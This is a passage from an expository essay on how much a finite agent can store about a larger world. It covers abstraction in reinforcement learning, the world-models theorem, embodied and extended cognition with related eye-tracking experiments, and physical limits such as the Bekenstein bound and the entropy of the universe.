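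Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue that good groupings are more common than would be expected by chance. With blocks of two, they could coarse-grain about a third of the elementary rules to a two-colour rule, but only about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour rules. A short elementary rule generates the whole rule for blocks, so the rule for blocks is far from random. They conjecture from numerical evidence that nearly every cellular automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale, but they have no proof.

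### Keeping what matters for reward

An agent that acts can choose what to store based on what affects its success. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, usually represents a world as a list of states and actions, with a reward for each action in each state and the probability of each possible next state. State abstraction shortens the list by merging states. In the strictest version, called bisimulation, two states may merge only if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to each merged group with the same probability. This is the condition for a model to run by itself, extended to include actions and chance.

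Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with 100 rooms, each with a lamp that may be on or off, and the lamps never affect its deliveries. A full description of the robot's room and all the lamps takes 107 bits. If we merge states that differ only in the lamps, seven bits are enough.

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, looked for the smallest simulated world that an AI agent being tested could not tell from a full simulation. Such a world only has to produce the right observations and rewards, with the right probabilities, for every sequence of actions, so a test world for a simple robot can leave out the quantum dynamics of the whole planet. A model that stores the whole history of actions and outcomes always meets this standard, but it can store more than it needs, and Rosas and colleagues compare it to Borges's character Funes, who could forget nothing. Merging all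 histories that lead to the same predictions gives the smallest model that relies only on information from the past.

Some worlds allow even smaller models if the calculations may use negative numbers in place of probabilities. The final predictions are still correct, but nobody can read the intermediate steps as a sequence of events. Rosas and colleagues conclude there is a trade-off between a model's efficiency and how well people can understand it.

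An agent that needs only to compare courses of action can discard still more. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less. Agents estimate it through repeated updates, each of which adds the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the possible next states. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues call two models value equivalent if they give the same updates for chosen sets of policies (rules for selecting actions) and value functions.

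Suppose an action leads with equal probability to state X, worth 0, or state Y, worth 20. A model in which the action always leads to state Z, worth 10, produces the same update because the action's average value is still 10, even though the model never predicts the right state. Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity should aim for models like this, because an agent trained to predict every next state as accurately as possible can fail to find a value-equivalent model that would have fitted into its memory. They think this explains part of the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go and chess without being given the rules.

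Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) combine this idea with rate-distortion theory in *Deciding What to Model*. They measure error by how much a simplified model changes the value updates, rather than by the fraction of wrong bits. The agent repeatedly works out which simplified model to aim for as it learns more about its surroundings. The paper's guarantee covers both the simplest model that achieves a required level of performance and the best model for a given capacity.

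### How accurate a capable agent's model must be

A rough model may be enough for one task and too rough for many. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of how its world changes, even if nobody designed it to have one. Their goals are sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, and the agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. From the agent's choices, an observer can work out the probability P that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

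√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses an agent's choices between incompatible goals. If the agent would rather bet that an action will succeed more than 30 times in 100 than 30 or fewer, but would rather bet on 31 or fewer than on more than 31, its choices imply a success rate of about 31 per cent.

For an event with a probability of one half, a perfect agent that can handle 51 sub-goals must have a model accurate to within 0.1. With 5,001 sub-goals, the model must be accurate to within 0.01. The model can leave out rare events. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, the error allowed at 51 sub-goals is more than six times that probability, so the agent need not know that the event can happen. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action need not have a model of the probabilities at all.

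They tested their method on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to worlds the agent sees only in part, to agents that act partly at random, and to less general agents.

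None of this requires an agent to model the world in full detail. The original theorem assumes a finite list of states and goals that refer only to those states. If the states are empty road, flowing traffic and jams, an agent that can achieve many goals about traffic needs an accurate model of traffic, but not of the molecules in the cars. A rough model can therefore support general abilities if it is accurate at its own level of detail. The more levels the goals refer to, the more the agent has to store.

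### The big world hypothesis

Even a model tailored to one task may not fit in an agent's memory. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in 2024 that this is normal. The Canadian AI institute Amii (2023) summarises an earlier talk by Javed on their "big world hypothesis", which holds that in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent therefore cannot represent the best policy or the true value of its situation, and has to use approximations.

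In practice, the main consequence is that the agent should never stop learning. Suppose it must predict whether the next cell in a long row is black, and 90 per cent of cells are black in some stretches and 10 per cent in others. Each stretch is a million cells long, the two kinds are equally common, and the agent can store only one number. If it stores the overall average, it will be right half the time. If it stores a recent average, which is called tracking, it will be right about 90 per cent of the time, except briefly after each new stretch begins. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) therefore measures a learner by the errors it makes at the time, rather than by how much it later forgets.

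Researchers usually study this situation by imposing a limit on the agent. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) describes a small agent that cannot store all the information in a much bigger world. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) argues that such limits can be arbitrary and hard to build in, and that they may reduce the benefit of giving an agent more capacity. It instead puts the agent inside the world, so the agent is always smaller than the world, however large it becomes.

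Their world is a "universal-local environment", universal because it can carry out any computation and local because every place in it follows the same rule and depends only on a few places nearby. Their example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on an endless grid in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite region of such a world. Some of its cells receive input, some produce output, and the rest are its internal state. Everything outside the region is the agent's environment, which it can observe only in part.

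Lewandowski and colleagues then prove that the number of internal states limits what the agent can do. An agent with 16 internal states that keeps receiving the same input must return to an earlier state within 16 steps, and from then on its behaviour repeats. There are always longer patterns that it cannot produce. This is the counting argument applied to behaviour. In the new setting, the limit follows from the agent's place in the world, without a separate assumption about memory, though the argument is no stronger.

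The more original proposal is a goal for the agent, called interactivity. It is the amount by which knowing the agent's past reduces the algorithmic information in its future inputs and outputs. If the next 1,000 bits of behaviour are all zeros, interactivity is close to zero because the behaviour is simple. If they are random and unrelated to the past, it is also close to zero, because knowing the past does not shorten their description. If they repeat 1,000 random bits from the past, it is about 1,000 bits. The highest interactivity an agent can reach grows roughly in proportion to its capacity.

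Lewandowski and colleagues propose that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting, though they call this thesis speculative. The last example is a reason to doubt it, because a machine that plays the same random tape over and over has high interactivity but adapts to nothing.

No program can calculate interactivity in general, so their experiments use a substitute measure. It compares two copies of the agent's predictor, one frozen and the other still learning, and rewards behaviour that only the learning copy can predict. An agent that stops learning scores zero because the two copies are then the same. Continual learning is therefore necessary for a high score, but mostly because of how the score is defined. An agent with some other goal, such as delivering parcels, might not have to keep learning.

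In the experiment, the agent observed only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network with several layers chose the actions, and a simple linear predictor forecast them. The network was either a deep linear network, in which every layer only multiplies and adds, or a ReLU network, a common nonlinear kind that also turns negative numbers into zero between layers. The deep linear networks kept their interactivity up by producing slowly changing waves, and did better with more layers and slightly better with wider ones. The interactivity of the ReLU networks collapsed, and their actions had no predictable pattern.

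Nonlinear networks can represent far more functions, so the result suggests that the ability to keep learning matters more here than the range of functions a network can represent. But the experiments used networks with at most four layers and a horizon of only ten steps. Lewandowski and colleagues concede that their training method can become unstable in deep networks, which might explain part of the difference.

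### When the missing details matter

A detail that seems useless today may matter later. Suppose a hospital records only whether each patient's temperature was normal, and doctors later discover a disease whose first sign is a slight rise within the normal range. No analysis of the records can identify the early cases, because analysis cannot add information about the world that the records lack. In chaotic systems, even tiny omitted differences can grow until they change the outcome.

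If the coarse state determines its own next state, this cannot happen to predictions at the coarse level. The model of rule 146 always correctly predicts which blocks of three are completely black, whatever the individual cells do. For most real systems, nobody has found a useful coarse description that is exact in this sense. Physicists can often give probabilities for what the missing details will do, and an agent can store some extra detail as a precaution or look again when it needs to know more. But storing extra detail uses memory, and looking again works only if the evidence still exists.

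A change of goal can also make a good model useless. In the earlier example, replacing states X and Y with state Z made no difference when X was worth 0, Y 20 and Z 10. If a new goal makes X and Y worth 6 each and Z worth nothing, the true value of the action is 6, but the model gives 0. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and value functions, until only the true model is left. A world with ten states and two actions has 180 independent transition probabilities, and two sufficiently different policies with ten independent value functions are enough to determine them all.

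Defenders of rough models can reply that no agent has to prepare for every conceivable goal. People change their minds about where to drive, but they seldom start to care about the position of one molecule in the road. The smallest predictive model of Rosas and colleagues works whatever the agent wants, because it preserves everything that could affect the agent's observations, but it may need much more memory than a model for a single goal. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that one automaton often has several valid coarse-grainings, so an observer can choose the one that suits its interests from those the automaton's rule allows.

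Demski and Garrabrant's work raises an objection about learning. If every hypothesis an agent can store is false, the agent loses the Bayesian guarantees that assume one of its hypotheses is true. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time and that it does so 70 per cent of the time, and at first gives them equal probability. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 70 per cent by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of about 100 heads or tails is typical, which makes the agent favour one false hypothesis by more than 10^36 to one. If the tosses continue for long enough, the surplus will reverse and the agent will become just as certain of the other hypothesis.

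But a rough hypothesis, such as "three of the six switches are up", can leave out a great deal and still be true. Rule 128 is exactly true of the blocks in rule 146, so an agent that observes and predicts only the blocks can have the truth about them among its hypotheses. The usual guarantees then apply to its predictions. This reply depends on finding a coarse description that has reliable laws of its own and is small enough to store. An agent that has not found one can at least notice that something is wrong. If events it gives a 70 per cent probability keep happening half the time, it has reason to try a new hypothesis, such as that the coin is fair.

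## The view that an agent can look instead of storing

A rough model leaves out details that may turn out to matter, but an agent can often find them by looking. For example, a person in a room with a clock doesn't have to remember the time. In the 1990s several researchers argued that minds normally work this way, and that people store much less about their surroundings than they think.

### The world as its own model

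Mobile robots of the 1980s typically combined their sensor readings into a central map, planned a route on it and then moved. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the map was a mistake and that a robot should use the world as its own best model. His robots had several simple controllers, each linking sensors directly to motors without using a shared map. In one robot, the first controller prevented collisions, the second made the robot wander, and the third sent it towards distant places that its sensors had detected.

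Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected drink cans from people's desks. Its arm reached out whenever the wheels stopped turning, and its hand closed whenever something broke a beam of infrared light between the fingers. The controllers that drove Herbert up to a can sent no message to the arm. Herbert did not need to store the fact that it had arrived, because the arm could check the wheels. If someone put a can into its hand, Herbert took it away as if it had found the can itself.

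Brooks opposed the idea of a single objective model that identifies every object and tracks it over time, but he allowed partial models that served a particular task. Toto, another robot from his laboratory, stored the landmarks it passed so that it could find its way back to them. The historical survey *Intelligence without Representation* quotes a later paper in which Brooks remarked that critics often took him to be rejecting representation altogether.

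The psychologist Kevin O'Regan proposed in 1992 that the visible world acts as an outside memory. O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, compare looking with remembering. You can call your kitchen to mind whenever you like, even if you aren't thinking about it now, and you can see any part of a scene as soon as you turn your eyes or attention to it. O'Regan and Noë think this explains why people feel that they see everything at once. People check whether they can see a detail by looking at it, so they find that they do see it. In the same way, a refrigerator light seems to be always on because it is on whenever anyone opens the door.

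On this account, a perceiver mostly needs to know how sensations change with movement. For example, when the eye moves along a straight line, the line keeps falling on the same receptors, so their signals stay the same. This would happen even if the nerve fibres between the eye and the brain were jumbled. A brain that relied on this rule could recognise a straight line without first building an undistorted picture of it. O'Regan and Noë mainly want to explain why seeing feels as it does, but their claim that people look things up could be right even if that explanation is wrong.

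In one of O'Regan's experiments, people had to learn to tell apart three unfamiliar symbols that resembled Chinese characters. Each symbol vanished as soon as the viewer's eyes moved from its centre. People needed hundreds of trials, and afterwards they often failed to recognise a symbol when it appeared only half a degree from where they had learnt it. Yet people can pick out a target from a series of pictures shown at eight per second, which is too fast to look around each one. O'Regan and Noë reply that a few familiar features may be enough to do this.

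Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, apply a similar idea to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook, so he looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They require that he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds in it. They are less sure whether he must also have consciously accepted the information earlier.

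Whatever Otto's case implies about belief, it does not avoid the counting argument, because a notebook is a part of the world with limited room. In *The Notebook*, a story in Philosophy Now, Otto fills his up. A notebook also differs from O'Regan's outside memory because Otto has to copy each fact into it, which someone looking at a scene does not have to do.

### What access saves

Suppose the four memory switches control a sensor that can read any one of the six outside switches. Three of the memory switches have eight possible combinations, enough to specify which outside switch to read, and the fourth can record the result. The agent can then find the setting of any outside switch, although its memory cannot store all six settings. The mechanism that points the sensor also takes up part of the world, but the same mechanism works for all six switches.

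Access also helps with questions about many switches at once. To find out whether an odd number of the outside switches are up, the memory can run through the six addresses and flip its spare switch each time the sensor reads "up". A complete copy of a row of a million switches would take a million bits. An address in that row takes 20 bits, so 21 bits are enough to find out whether an odd number are up, and about 40 are enough to count them.

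Some harder questions also need little memory. In 2005 the computer scientist Omer Reingold proved that a machine can work out whether a route connects two points in a maze while storing only a fixed number of addresses, however large the maze is. The machine may have to look at the same junctions many times.

In general, an agent with less memory has to look more often. Suppose a million cards lie in a row, and an agent wants to know whether any two have the same number. If it can remember only one card, the simplest method is to compare the first card with all those after it, then do the same with the second card, and so on. An agent with more memory can compare a batch of cards with the rest in one pass.

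| Cards the agent can remember | Looks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 500 billion |
| 1,000 | About 500 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 million |

The arrangement of the world also matters, because looking saves the most memory when a simple rule predicts where facts are. In a library with a million books in alphabetical order, a reader can find any title in about 20 looks by starting in the middle and ruling out half of the remaining books each time. If the books were in random order, the reader would have to look at half a million of them on average. A catalogue would avoid this search, but it would need a 20-bit position for every book, or 20 million bits in all. The catalogue could be kept in the library instead of the reader's memory, but someone would have to compile it.

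An agent can't take in more information than the bandwidth of its senses multiplied by the time it spends looking. By one common estimate, a human eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second. Over eighty years without a break, that comes to about 2.5 × 10^16 bits. A grain of sand can contain more than 10^19 atoms, so an eye would need at least 400 such lifetimes to take in one bit about each of them.

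Looking does not increase how much an agent can store at once. But it lets the agent change which facts it stores as its needs change, so the agent may be able to answer every question that comes up without ever having a description of the whole.

### Copying blocks

Psychologists have measured how much people store when they are free to look. Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz had people copy patterns of coloured blocks, and concluded that people try to use as little short-term memory as possible (*Memory Representations in Natural Tasks*, 1995). Pelz's *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task* gives detailed figures for a version with real blocks. Each person faced a board with a model made of eight blocks in four colours, a supply of loose blocks, and an empty area for the copy. They could use only one hand, and Pelz asked them to work as fast as possible without making mistakes. A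 headset tracked their gaze.

In about 40 per cent of moves, people looked at the model, picked up a block, looked at the model again and put the block down. Pelz thinks they got the colour from the first look and the position from the second. On average, the fourteen people looked at the model 1.51 times per block, and placed only 12 per cent of the blocks without looking at it. They could have remembered more, because in an earlier experiment on a computer screen, people copied patterns of up to four blocks from memory with few errors.

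Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997), in *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*, argue that such eye movements are central to thought at time scales of about a third of a second. "Deictic" means pointing, and a person's gaze can work like a pointer in a computer program. A person can think of a particular block as "the block I am looking at" without memorising its colour or position.

People did remember something about the model. They looked at it 2.0 times for the first block but 1.2 times for the last, though the last block may also have been easier because only one place remained to fill. Pelz concludes that people balance memory against eye movements according to how much effort each takes.

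If so, people should remember more when looking takes more effort. Draschkow, Kallmayer and Nobre (2021), in *When Natural Behavior Engages Working Memory*, tested this with 24 people in virtual reality. Each person copied model arrangements of eight objects, picking the objects from a set that also included others. The model was in line with the workspace or 45, 90 or 135 degrees to one side, and people had to turn further to see it at larger angles. To copy an object, they needed to know what it was and where it went. Draschkow and colleagues counted how many of these facts people used between one look at the model and the next.

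When the model was in line with the workspace, people used just one fact in 60 per cent of cases. They picked up the right object, then looked again to see where it went. With the model at 135 degrees, they did this in less than 30 per cent of cases, and the average rose from about one fact to about two. The share of cases in which people used four facts, enough to copy two objects, rose from about 1 per cent to 10 per cent. Even then, most people used far fewer than the roughly four items they can hold in typical laboratory tests.

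People finished sooner when they looked less often and relied more on memory, although the benefit levelled off at two or three facts. Luo and Franchak (2022) list other influences on this trade-off, including time pressure, the consequences of errors and previous training.

In *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour*, Kumle, Li and colleagues (2026) combined data from 220 people who did the same kind of task. Again, people relied more on memory when they had to turn further to see the model. Those who used memory more than others in one condition tended to do so in the other, and 30 people who returned after a week or more showed similar habits. In a group of 100, standard tests of memory capacity and control of attention together explained only about 8 per cent of the differences in how much people relied on memory, so how much people can store is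 a poor guide to how much they choose to use.

Kumle and colleagues add that people sometimes look again at things they still remember, so the number of facts they use may be lower than the number they have stored. They also distinguish the copying task, in which people take in information a little at a time, from leaving oneself reminders, as Otto does to move information out of his head. They describe an earlier study that found no correlation between how much people relied on memory in the two kinds of task.

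### Changes that people miss

Experiments on change blindness seem to be more direct evidence that people lack a detailed inner picture. In 1997 Ronald Rensink, O'Regan and James Clark showed people two alternating versions of a photograph, with a blank grey screen for 80 milliseconds between them. On average, people took about five seconds to find a change to something of central interest, and about eleven seconds to find one in the background. Without the blank screen, they needed only about a second.

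O'Regan and Noë explain this by how sudden changes attract attention. Normally, a change causes a flicker at one place in the scene, and people look there. A blank screen makes the whole scene flicker, so nothing draws them to the change. They have to search the picture bit by bit, and can find the change only if they remember what was there before.

Some philosophers and scientists inferred that the richness of visual experience is a "grand illusion". Noë, Pessoa and Thompson, in *Beyond the Grand Illusion*, reply that this inference either assumes that seeing means building a detailed model in the brain or rests on a mistaken view of what visual experience is like. Ordinary people correctly believe that the scene in front of them is detailed, but they have no opinion about whether their brains contain a copy of it.

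But people could miss a change even if they had stored everything. Suppose the memory copies four outside switches, someone flips one of them, and the memory copies all four again over the old record. Both copies were perfect, but the new one doesn't show that a switch moved. Detecting the change would have required comparing the new settings with the old record before overwriting it. Change blindness may likewise occur because people don't compare what they see now with what they stored earlier.

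Daniel Simons and colleagues found evidence for this in a 2002 experiment. A person carrying a basketball stopped pedestrians to ask for directions, and accomplices secretly took the ball away during the conversation. Many of the pedestrians did not mention any change, but when asked specifically about a ball, some of them remembered it and could describe its unusual colours. Ryan and Cohen (2001) object to O'Regan and Noë on similar grounds. They argue that memory research has shown that people store representations of objects and their relations, and that these representations help them detect changes.

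The block-copying experiments are better evidence for the view than change blindness is, because they show directly that people go back for information they could have stored, whereas a missed change could have several causes. Pelz's results suggest that people do store some of what they see, and neither kind of experiment shows that they store nothing.

### Facts that nobody can look up

An agent can look only at what exists now and is within reach of its senses. It can't see inside a locked safe, reread a letter that someone has burned, or observe a distant star as it is today. Quantum theory further limits what a measurement can reveal. The agent also can't see the future or what would have happened if it had acted differently.

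In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) agrees with Brooks that creatures can do a surprising amount without reasoning if their senses are tuned to the features that matter for the task. But he objects that a creature may need to prepare for a danger it cannot yet perceive, or to anticipate what another creature will do. He argues that some kinds of perception, learning and control either require concepts and representations or are much easier with them.

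Defenders of looking can answer part of this objection. An agent that looks frequently needs to predict only as far as its next look. A driver travelling at 30 metres a second who glances away for one second has to anticipate only the next 30 metres, not the whole journey, and can correct any mistake on looking back. But this works only if the agent still has time to react to what it sees. A sailor who leaves harbour without a forecast may be too far from land to return safely by the time a storm is visible.

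Agents can also find out what would happen by trying it. Clark and Chalmers discuss the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape through 90 degrees on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the same turn takes about a second. Players can therefore test whether a shape will fit by turning it and looking. This is useful when trials are quick and reversible. A chess player who tries out a sacrifice on the board has already made the move, and an engineer cannot test whether a bridge is safe by waiting to see if it collapses. They can experiment on another board or a scale model, but then they are relying on a representation again.

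An agent also needs some kind of model to decide where to look. Ryan and Cohen point out that stored representations guide how people explore a scene. O'Regan and Noë can reply that a sudden movement attracts attention without any plan, but in the change-blindness experiments a blank screen is enough to make this guidance fail.

In the ring of six switches, for example, the pattern of settings moves one place to the right every second. Suppose a sensor can read one switch per second. If it stays at one switch for six seconds, it reads every setting in the pattern. If it moves one place to the right each second, it reads the same setting six times. Both procedures produce six readings, but only someone who knows how the ring works can tell that the first gives the whole pattern and the second gives only one setting.

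Knowing where to look can still take far less memory than storing what is there. The ring's law would be just as short for a million switches as for six. An agent that does not know the law can try to discover it by looking, but it will have to remember some of what it sees. For example, after watching one switch for twelve seconds, it could notice that the last six readings repeat the first six, but only if it had stored the first six.

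## How much information can a region of space hold?

An agent that looks at the world still has to store some of what it sees, and the counting argument assumes that its storage is finite. In the physics of Newton and Laplace, even a single particle in a box could store unlimited information. It could sit at any point along a continuous line, so the endless decimal digits of its distance from one wall could encode any number of books. In quantum theory, a particle with limited energy cannot have a perfectly sharp position, so a measurement can reliably distinguish only finitely many positions in the box.

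Physicists use entropy to measure how many states a system could be in. If a system with a given energy and size could be in any of N distinguishable states, its entropy is S = k ln N, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Dividing the greatest possible entropy by k ln 2 gives the storage capacity in bits.

### Lowering a box towards a black hole

The first general limit came from black holes, regions whose gravity is so strong that not even light can leave them. According to the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never decreases. But someone who pours a glass of tea into a black hole, in an example from Bekenstein, in *Black holes and information theory*, removes the tea's entropy from the outside world. In 1972, as a graduate student, Jacob Bekenstein proposed that the hole makes up for the loss because it has an entropy of its own, proportional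 to the area A of its horizon, the surface from which nothing returns. Two years later Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes radiate, which fixed the proportion:

S = kc³A/(4Għ)

Here c is the speed of light, G is Newton's gravitational constant and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Nobody has measured a black hole's entropy, but Bousso (2018), in *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, calls the theoretical evidence for it overwhelming.

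Bousso also retraces how Bekenstein got from this formula to a limit on ordinary matter. Suppose a round box has radius R, entropy S and total energy E, including the energy of its mass. To break the second law, someone would have to drop the box into a black hole while adding as little energy as possible, because energy makes the horizon grow. The best method is to lower the box slowly on a string. The descending box does work on the winch above, so it has less energy left to give the hole. A box with no size could give up all its energy this way, and the hole would swallow its entropy without growing. The centre of a real box can get no closer to the horizon than R before the bottom goes in. The calculation then has four steps:

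1. At that distance from a hole of mass M, the box has only a fraction Rc²/(4GM) of its energy left. For a box with a radius of 10 cm and a hole with a radius of 1 km, this is one part in 20,000. The hole's mass grows by ER/(4GM).
2. The horizon's area is 16πG²M²/c⁴, so this extra mass increases it by 8πGER/c⁴.
3. By the formula for black-hole entropy, the hole gains 2πkRE/(ħc).
4. If total entropy cannot fall, the box cannot have contained more entropy than the hole gains.

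The result is the Bekenstein bound:

S ≤ 2πkRE/(ħc)

The hole's mass cancels because a hole twice as heavy gets half as much energy from the box, but each joule raises its entropy twice as much. Newton's constant cancels too, so the bound depends only on the box and should hold even when no black hole is nearby.

Dividing the bound by *k* ln 2 and writing the energy as *mc*² gives a limit of about 2.6 × 10^43 × *m* × *R* bits, where *m* is the mass in kilograms and *R* is the radius in metres. One kilogram within a radius of 10 cm, roughly the mass and size of a human brain, can therefore hold at most about 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

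Ordinary matter holds far less information than this limit allows. The entropy of a kilogram of water at room temperature is about 4 × 10^26 bits, nearly all of it in molecular motion that nobody could use as memory. Turning the whole kilogram into light inside the same sphere would raise the entropy to about 3 × 10^31 bits, still only a hundred-billionth of the limit. The bound is good evidence that a brain's capacity is finite, but a very poor estimate of that capacity.

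### The limit by area

Adding mass raises the Bekenstein bound, but a sphere can hold only so much mass before it collapses into a black hole. *Jerusalem Lectures on Black Holes and Quantum Information* (2014) derives a second limit from this. Suppose an object sits inside a sphere of area A, and a shell of matter falls onto it with just enough mass to form a black hole that fills the sphere. The black hole's entropy is kc³A/(4Għ). If entropy cannot decrease, the object's original entropy was at most this amount.

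For a sphere with a radius of 10 cm, this limit is about 1.7 × 10^68 bits. Reaching it would take a black hole with the mass of eleven Earths, for which the energy and area limits are equal. For a lighter object of the same size, the energy limit is lower.

Doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its volume by eight but its area by only four, so the storage capacity of a growing pile of memory chips increases faster than the limit, which is proportional to area. Gravity would turn the pile into a black hole before it could exceed the limit, at a radius of about 400 million kilometres if it had the density of water. In 1993 the physicist Gerard 't Hooft developed this observation into the holographic principle. *Entropy applications in cosmology* (2026) states the principle as a requirement that, in any consistent quantum theory of gravity, the area of a region's boundary, not its volume,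 limits the number of independent quantum states inside. The limit is roughly one bit for each Planck area, about 2.6 × 10^-70 square metres.

The simple version fails for the universe as a whole. In an infinite space evenly filled with radiation, the entropy inside a sphere grows with its volume, so a large enough sphere contains more entropy than its area allows. The expansion of space can keep such a sphere from collapsing. Bousso's more general version counts only the entropy that passes through a sheet of light rays converging from the surface.

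### How many bits the universe has

In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd applied such limits to everything within the distance light could have travelled since the big bang. His figures are rough because he drops factors of about ten. Ignoring gravity, he gets a maximum of about 10^90 bits, since matter has the most entropy when all of it has turned into radiation. The limit by area gives about 10^120 bits, but Lloyd warns that any figure including gravity is provisional until physicists have a full quantum theory of gravity.

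Lloyd also calculated how many operations matter can perform. In quantum theory, a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/(2E) to change from one state to another that is perfectly distinguishable from it. A kilogram of matter can therefore make at most about 5 × 10^50 such changes per second, and all the matter in the universe can have made at most about 10^120 since the big bang. Lloyd's generous estimate of the storage in all the world's computers in 2001 was 10^21 bits.

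Lloyd interprets these numbers as both the most that a computer made of all the matter in the universe could do and the least that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe accurately. If he is right on both counts, nothing smaller than the universe could run such a simulation. But the numbers are based on every state the universe could be in, and a recipe like Tegmark's could specify one history in far fewer bits.

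In *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, Egan and Lineweaver (2009) estimate the actual entropy of the observable universe at 3.1 × 10^104 *k*, nearly all of it in the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies. The leftover radiation and neutrinos from the big bang contribute only about 10^90 *k*. The total exceeds Lloyd's 10^90 bits for matter because Lloyd's figure leaves out black holes.

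The observable universe contains everything whose light has had time to reach us. Its radius is now about 47 billion light-years, because space has expanded while that light travelled. Egan and Lineweaver also consider a smaller region, with a radius of 15.7 billion light-years. Its boundary is the cosmic event horizon. Light that sets out today from beyond it will never reach us, because the expansion of space is accelerating. Physicists calculate this horizon's entropy with the same formula they use for a black hole, which gives 2.6 × 10^122 *k*. Egan and Lineweaver note that this is also the holographic limit on how much entropy the region could contain, though it may greatly overestimate that amount.

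Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, updated these figures with newer measurements and got 2.99 × 10^122 *k* for the event horizon. That number depends on dark energy, which causes the acceleration, staying constant forever. If dark energy decays, there may be no such horizon. Their figure for giant black holes is less settled, because the paper gives 8.6 × 10^101 *k* in one place and about 1.8 × 10^103 *k* in another.

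| Estimate | What it covers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd, without gravity | Most that matter could hold within the distance light has travelled | 10^90 |
| Lloyd, with gravity | Limit by area for the same region | 10^120 |
| Egan and Lineweaver | Entropy of the observable universe | 4.5 × 10^104 |
| Egan and Lineweaver | Entropy of everything inside the event horizon | 1.7 × 10^103 |
| Egan and Lineweaver | Entropy of the event horizon | 3.8 × 10^122 |
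| Profumo and colleagues | Entropy of the event horizon | 4.3 × 10^122 |

### The part against the whole

Even a kilogram of matter that reached the Bekenstein bound would fall short of the figure for the event horizon by a factor of about 10^80. The whole Earth could hold at most about 10^75 bits, still too few by a factor of more than 10^47. If space is infinite, the gap may be infinite too. A part could then use the loophole for infinite collections of states only if it were infinitely large or had infinite energy.

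A small region can, however, have more possible states than the matter and radiation in a much larger one. A black hole with an entropy of 10^90 bits would have a mass of about 2.6 million suns and a radius of less than eight million kilometres. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way is heavier than that, so it has more possible states than Lloyd's estimate allows for all the matter and radiation in the observable universe. Like the five memory switches that always match the other five, a black hole could in principle have a different state for every arrangement of the ordinary matter outside it.

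Such a black hole would be useless as a memory, because nobody outside could read it unless its contents leaked out in radiation, which would take vastly longer than the present age of the universe. It would also have to represent the other black holes, many of which have far more entropy. To reach 10^122 bits, a black hole would need a horizon about as large as the cosmic event horizon. Maynard Smith's remark that no calculator smaller than the universe could hold the necessary information is therefore wrong if "universe" means ordinary matter, but close to right if it includes everything that gravity allows.

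### What the bound applies to

These comparisons assume that the Bekenstein bound is true and that it limits information. Physicists have argued about both since the early 1980s. William Unruh and Robert Wald objected that the second law does not need the bound, because thermal radiation near a black hole pushes up on the box as water pushes up on a cork, which changes how much energy the hole receives. Bekenstein replied that this push is negligible for some thick boxes. Pelath and Wald, in *Comment on entropy bounds and the generalized second law*, then showed that under Bekenstein's assumptions the bound follows simply from the fact that thermal matter has the most entropy possible for its energy and volume. A box that broke the bound would therefore violate those assumptions but not the second law. This undermines the derivation from black holes but does not disprove the bound.

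*The Bekenstein Bound* (Page 2018) lists many counterexamples, which challenge the limit more directly. Most depend on what counts as the system. For instance, the fields between metal plates can have negative energy, which would make the limit negative. Bekenstein responded by including the energy of the plates. But if E covers a complete system, R is hard to define. A hydrogen atom's wave function shrinks with distance but never reaches zero, so no finite sphere strictly encloses the atom.

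Page tried defining a system of radius R as one that looks exactly like empty space outside that radius. The bound then fails for systems that are almost empty. Suppose a box has a small probability *q* of containing one particle of energy ε and is otherwise empty. Its average energy is *q*ε, and its entropy is roughly *kq*(1 + ln(1/*q*)). Both shrink as *q* does, but the entropy shrinks more slowly, so for small enough *q* it exceeds any fixed multiple of the energy. In Page's calculated examples, this happens only when the bound is below about 0.0002 bits, so although the failure matters for the theorem, it has no practical use in building a memory.

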